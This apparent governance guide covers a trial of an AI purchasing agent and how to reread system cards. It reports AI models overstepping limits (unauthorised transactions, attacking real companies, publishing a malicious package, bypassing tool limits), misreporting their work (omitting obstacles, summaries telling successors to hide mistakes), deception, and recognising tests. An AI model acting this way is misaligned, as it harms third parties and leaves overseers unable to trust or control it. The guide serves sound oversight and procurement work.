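In a decision memo dated 7 December 2026, the governance lead recommends that the finance director approve an eight-week trial of an agent for ordering office supplies, starting on 4 January 2027, but not approve wider use yet. The agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, reads the office-supplies mailbox and approved price lists, and drafts about 50 orders a day, each of which a buyer must approve. The worst plausible harms are payment to a fraudster, repeated unwanted orders, and sending one supplier's prices to another. In OpenAI's workplace tests, Astra made unauthorised transactions at a rate of 4.3% and leaked data at a rate of 4.5%, even with instructions on when to ask (system card PDF of 3 September 2026, from page 28). Those tests were designed to provoke mistakes and do not forecast the company's losses.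 The governance lead has found no published test of this tool. During the trial, the payment provider must enforce limits of $500 per order and $5,000 per day, and the vendor must not change the model. The agent must start a new session for each order, email only approved suppliers, and be unable to add suppliers, change bank details or edit its own permissions. The trial passes if buyers reject no more than 3 of 2,000 drafts as unauthorised, and a second person rechecks 200 approved orders. It stops immediately if money goes to an unapproved account or confidential prices leave the company. The vendor has not said whether OpenAI's monitoring can pause an order in this tool. The finance director owns the remaining risk, which is a loss of up to $25,000 in a five-day week if the agent and the buyers both fail, and disclosure of prices in the mailbox. The next decision is due on 5 March 2027,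 or earlier if the vendor proposes a new model.

The pass mark depends on the loss the company can bear. By the extended rule of three, 3 failures in 2,000 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.4%. If the finance director finds that too high, the company needs a stricter pass mark or a longer trial.

### Ten questions for the vendor

The company's earlier questions established which model and settings the product uses. The next ten concern the controls.

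| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What enforces the spending limit? | "The payment service rejects the order. Here is a rejected test order." | "We instruct the agent to respect your budget." |
| 2. Can the agent change its own permissions? | "No. Only your administrator can, and the log records every change." | "Permissions are fully configurable." |
| 3. What counts as approval? | "A logged-in buyer presses a button. Email replies don't count." | "The agent always checks with the user." |
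| 4. What can the agent read? | A list of mailboxes and folders, with a reason for each | "It works best with full access." |
| 5. What happens when a supplier emails new bank details? | "The agent can't edit them. A person calls the number on file." | "Our AI is excellent at spotting fraud." |
| 6. Which confirmation policy do you use? | The text, its date and any differences from OpenAI's | "We follow industry best practice." |
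| 7. What does the agent remember between orders? | "Each order starts a new session. Only these four fields carry over." | "It gets to know your business." |
| 8. How many planted emails did you test, and how many worked? | "We tried 400 on this version in November, and 3 worked. Here they are." | "Astra is the most secure model available." |
| 9. How do we stop the agent, and what happens to open orders? | A demonstration in which unfinished orders stay on hold | "Our support team is available day and night." |
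| 10. Who pays for an order nobody authorised? | A contract clause with an amount | "That has never happened to a customer." |

An unwelcome answer isn't necessarily evasive. A vendor that admits 3 of 400 attacks worked gives the company something to investigate, and one that refuses all liability at least makes its position clear. The company should ask the vendor to demonstrate what it claims in the first, second and ninth answers, because a salesperson may sincerely believe the product has a control that it lacks.

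### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision about its own model in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved it after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users.

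Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in other ways. It was better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before the work is done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its authority and letting it push through obstacles. The purchasing company faces the same trade-off, since an agent that keeps trying to find printer paper may also open an account with an unapproved supplier. An upgrade that makes the agent more persistent can therefore require stricter controls.

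Outsiders could see that OpenAI had cancelled a planned launch, which types of failure it blamed and who explained the decision, but not the failure rates, the number of tests, the bar the model missed, or whether OpenAI had set that bar in advance. They also couldn't tell how much other pressures contributed. OpenAI had just paused work on its most capable models after the chatbot incident, although Mint notes that the incident involved a different model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. It adds that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review such decisions, which leaves open whether the group reviewed this one.

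The missing figures became more important on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says the release followed a delay to establish stronger safeguards. The new system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the two GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". This resembles one of the faults that contributed to OpenAI scrapping GPT-6.1. The new fault may be much milder, but without published results for GPT-6.1, nobody outside OpenAI can check how much the company improved the model or whether it applied the same standard.

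The shelving is good evidence that test results can lead OpenAI to stop a launch, at some cost to itself, but weak evidence about the safety of any model it does release. If a vendor proposes moving the purchasing tool to GPT-6.2 Astra, the company should start with the results on reporting in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), including the section "Blocker Deception", and repeat its own test with the missing price list.

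### Public purchasers, boards and regulators

A public purchaser can use the same findings as the company, but it has to treat bidders equally and justify its choice. It should put the controls in the tender as requirements, for example that the payment system must enforce limits outside the model. It can then give every bidder the same set of past orders and planted emails. If the tender asked for "the safest model" instead, bidders could simply quote launch pages. Winecoff and Bogen point out that technical documentation written for regulators will probably lack the practical details deployers need, so the tender has to ask for them.

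A board needs to know the most the company could lose, which harms it couldn't reverse, who is responsible for the risk and what would lead the company to stop the project, but it doesn't need the 4.3% figure. For a trial capped at $25,000 a week, a short report from the finance director is probably enough. The board should make the decision itself if the agent would handle large contracts, or if a failure could interrupt an essential service.

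A regulator is mainly concerned with whether the developer's claims are accurate and its safeguards are adequate for everyone, not just one company. It could ask OpenAI for the number of workplace tasks tested, the failed runs and the results with production safeguards on. It also needs to know which rules the developer applied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* concerns models covered by the EU AI Act and uses legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model that satisfies one framework may not satisfy the other.

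Two widely used standards cover much of this work. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and has four functions. Under "Map", an organisation documents the intended use and its possible harms. Under "Measure", it assesses the evidence and documents how far results apply beyond the test conditions, including the warning about adversarial rates. Under "Manage", it decides whether to proceed, chooses a response to each major risk and documents the remaining risk. "Govern" covers responsibilities, including those for suppliers. The White House called for a revision of the framework in July 2025, so a tender should name the edition it uses.

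ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires a risk assessment, a plan for treating the risks and an assessment of the effects on people and society. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the residual risk, so the finance director's signature on the memo would be useful evidence for an auditor. A vendor can be certified against the standard, but the certificate covers its management processes and doesn't show that the purchasing agent will stay within a $500 limit.

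### When to call in a technical specialist

A governance lead can do most of this without an engineer, but should get help in some situations:

- The company can't verify for itself that a control works outside the model. A security engineer can try to get past the limits using the agent's account.
- The agent can run code, use administrator passwords or reach systems beyond the one it was bought for.
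- The vendor has fine-tuned the model, or hosts an open-weight model with its own filters.
- The trial result is close to the pass mark, or two sound tests disagree and the answer would change the decision. This is work for a statistician or someone who designs evaluations.
- A failure could injure people or stop an essential service.

The specialist needs a narrow question, such as whether anyone using the agent's account can pay a supplier who isn't on the approved list. That may take a security engineer a day to answer, and the company should have the answer before the trial begins on 4 January. A broad question like "Is Astra safe?" could take months and still produce no usable answer.

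## Rereading after release: corrections, incidents and new versions

The purchasing company's decision memo, dated 7 December 2026, cites the Astra system card as it stood on 3 September. By the date of the memo, OpenAI had revised the card on at least three days. The governance lead has to find out whether any of those revisions affects the trial and keep watching for new ones.

### What OpenAI changed in the Astra card

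OpenAI lists its revisions in a change log at the front of the card. On 9 September it expanded the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after Astra's training and how the planted-target test relates to the Hugging Face attack. It also added a warning that a test without failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The log entry lists no changed scores, but anyone who had written "Astra does not attack unauthorised targets" on a claim sheet should now write "Astra did not attack unauthorised targets in this test".

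On the same day, OpenAI revised its section on metagaming (reasoning about being graded or monitored) to stress that OpenAI can measure only what Astra writes down. It also added examples and removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". The section may be clearer without the plot, but a customer who relied on the plot now needs a copy from before 9 September to check what it showed.

On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The log entry doesn't include the old values or the direction of the change, but a hospital can still check its decision against the corrected values. Astra's corrected score on HealthBench Professional is 64.7, against 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the hospital chose Astra over Sol because it scored higher, that reason still holds. If the hospital had required a score of at least 66, it would have to reopen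 the decision.

Another entry from 22 September matters more to the purchasing company. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. The memo's 4.3% rate of unauthorised transactions comes from the main text of the launch version. OpenAI didn't identify the updated tests in the log, so the lead has to check the appendix for a newer workplace result. The remaining entries extend the card to GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and dots.

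A change log can also be incomplete. The separate safety overview that OpenAI published at launch ends its point about alignment with the claim that Astra received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol. The card's summary makes the same claim but now follows it with a sentence about the limits of the tests, and the log has no entry for that sentence. The two texts may have differed from the start, but only someone with a launch-day copy of the card could tell.

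### Which changes should reopen a decision

Some changes are cosmetic. In July 2025 Anthropic added a footnote to its card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and fixed formatting errors, including a semicolon that should have been a comma. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, logged a revision of OpenAI's GPT-5 card in September 2026 that only replaced links.

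In September 2025 Anthropic also corrected the same Claude card's results for a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. It had published the right numbers four weeks earlier in an addendum for Claude Opus 4.1, so until the correction the two documents gave different numbers for the same test.

Interpretive changes alter what a reader can conclude from a result, as OpenAI's added warning did. They are the easiest changes to miss because the scores can stay the same.

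| Change | Example | Reopen the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic | Punctuation in the Claude Opus 4 card; links in the GPT-5 card | No |
| Numerical | Astra's HealthBench values | If the new number would have led to a different decision |
| Interpretive | The limits added to Astra's alignment section | If the decision relied on the earlier, broader reading |
| Added product | The appendix on dots | If the organisation uses that product |

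The lead can save time by writing next to each important number the value at which the decision would change. The ordering agent would need spending limits whether its rate of unauthorised transactions was 2% or 8%, so a revision to that rate is unlikely to affect them. The choice of model is more sensitive, because Astra was only 0.3 percentage points ahead of GPT-5.6 Terra on this measure and a small revision could reverse their order.

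### Launch-day numbers

Launch pages can change faster than cards. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived snapshots of the Astra launch page. At 2:23 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 September, the page listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At 5:20 p.m. the figures were 2% and 9.4%. By the next evening OpenAI had restored the original figures. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the first version and about a fifth in the second, so careful readers who saw the page at different times could have quoted quite different improvements.

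Sol's score on OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench rose from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI told Fortune that it was looking into going back to 5.5%, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Another change favoured a competitor's model, raising Claude Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional from 56.6% to 58.1%.

OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. That is plausible, and an outside engineer told Forlini that late changes are common before launches. But two Stanford researchers pointed out that the system card doesn't even give the number of items in the hallucination test. Without it, a reader can't work out whether chance could explain a difference between 2% and 4.2%. Waiting a few days and taking the number from a dated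 copy of the page is safer when a decision depends on it.

### From "very low" to "low"

A claim can also become outdated even if nobody corrects the document. In mid-2026 Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5 as "very low". In its August Risk Report and its card for Claude Fable 5.1, it raised the rating to "low", citing greater uncertainty. Between the two ratings, it discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests.

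Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes how the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In three incidents, Claude models were assigned to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

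- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
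- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

At first Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. It wrote that Claude had believed the systems were part of the exercise, and it was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped.

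On 9 September Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now saw two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. The other was recklessness, a tendency to continue even when this could cause harm.

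The new evidence came largely from resampling, in which Anthropic restarted the models from points within the recorded runs, sometimes after editing what they could see. When Anthropic made the signs that the network was real clearer, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, attacking much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

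The number of incidents also rose, from three to four. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that the July search had missed. They included an incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The lead should therefore treat the count in a first disclosure as a minimum.

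Earlier cards had disclosed milder versions of both faults. Fable 5 had rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business, even though it had earlier called the practice unethical. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's running programs to look for users' credentials. A careful reader could have learned from these cards that the models sometimes rationalised misconduct, but not that they would carry it out against real companies for hours.

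Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a cyber exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real networks.

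Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, so misconfigured access doesn't explain every incident.

Anthropic attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to uncertainty, so the change does not represent a measured increase in misconduct. The Risk Report contains other grounds for uncertainty. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

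How much the change matters depends on how the model is used. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary work, where nobody tells the model to conduct a cyberattack, and it found that Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three July incidents. A ministry that accepted "very low" as a reason to let a Claude model act without a person's approval should still review that decision.

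### Evidence outside the cards

The withdrawn explanation also shows why rereading one document isn't enough. Anthropic's 3 August correction to the July post changed only the name of an evaluation. Anthropic published its new explanation separately, so someone who went back to the original post could easily miss it.

Developers now publish more of this evidence between releases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) is part of an effort to report on model behaviour more often than system cards and risk reports allow. It covers four kinds of action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to get data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits.

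Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* describes one of the forms, a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched a description. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier ones. But they are closer to office work than a hacking exercise is. An ordering agent that fills in web forms could accept a supplier's terms in the same way, which is a good reason to keep the trial agent off the open web.

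OpenAI published six incident reports in September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. In one, agents working on a shared spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files, so they uploaded the workbook to a public service. In another, the summaries that some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol passed on to their next session included instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI's monitoring found misconduct of this kind in 2.15% of the summaries it checked during Sol's training and 0.27% during Astra's.

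OpenAI warns that the six incidents are individual cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. They are more useful as ideas for tests. For example, the purchasing company could make a price list too large to email and see whether the agent uploads it somewhere.

### When to reread

The time limits below are suggestions for a tool like the ordering agent. An agent with wider access needs shorter ones.

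| Event | What to reread or check | By when |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The new card's pages on the intended use; repeat the company's own tests | Before the vendor switches |
| Changed safeguards | Whether the cited results had those safeguards on; the vendor's answers on monitoring and fallback models | Before the change, or within a week of hearing about it |
| Correction | The revised passage and every row of the claim sheet that cites it | Within two weeks |
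| Incident | The company's controls against the same failure, then the developer's full analysis | Two working days for the controls; again when the analysis appears |
| New outside evaluation | Claims rated partly supported or unsupported | Next scheduled review, unless it contradicts a claim the decision needs |
| Changed safety framework | The definitions behind any threshold verdict on the claim sheet | Before comparing old and new verdicts |

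Readers need to check an incident twice because the company's first explanation may change. Anthropic replaced its first explanation after six weeks. OpenAI intends its new reporting process to release information even before the company has established the cause, so customers can expect more early accounts that later change. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, advising organisations that use agents, wrote that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do make the risk more than hypothetical. For most customers, that risk justifies testing a control the same week, but seldom switching the tool off.

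Outside evaluations often arrive late. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research, published on 5 November, covered models as of 15 July. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 by then, so the lead should check which models a review covers before reopening anything.

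Because some changes will go unannounced, the lead should also check the change logs and compare the current files with the saved ones every quarter, even if nothing has prompted a review.

### What to keep, and how to record a revision

A link is a poor record because it may lead to an outdated version. Anthropic published the Claude Opus 4 card without a change log, and the launch version has a different web address from the corrected one. A lead who had saved only the launch address could keep returning to the wrong numbers. The lead should save copies of launch pages and incident posts as well as cards, with the date and time of each download. Storing each file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, also helps. If a newly downloaded file has a different hash, its contents have changed, though perhaps only by a comma.

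When a number changes, the lead should add a new entry and keep the original. The example entry below uses the hallucination rates from Astra's launch page and a fictional hospital that copied the page the evening it was published.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Astra's hallucination rate in OpenAI's internal test |
| Value used | 2%, launch page, copy of 3 September 2026, 5:20 p.m. |
| Revised value | 4.2%, same page, 4 September 2026 |
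| Developer's reason | General fixes to give the best estimate; nothing specific to this test |
| Decision that relied on it | Trial of draft discharge letters, with a doctor reading every letter |
| Would the decision have been different? | No. The doctor's check does not depend on the rate |
| What changes now | Remove the 2% from the case for ending the doctor's check after the trial |
| Approved by | Medical director, with the date |

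The entry should record separately whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time and whether it is still right. The hospital did nothing wrong by copying a number from OpenAI's own page. But if it had planned to let some letters go out unread because 2% seemed low enough, it would have to stop and run its own test.

For the ordering agent, the lead can make the first entry before the trial starts on 4 January. The entry should record that the 4.3% comes from the launch version of the card, that OpenAI later updated some alignment tests, and whether the appendix has a newer figure for unauthorised transactions. The finance director should see the entry even if the figure is unchanged, because the memo they have to approve cites the older file.
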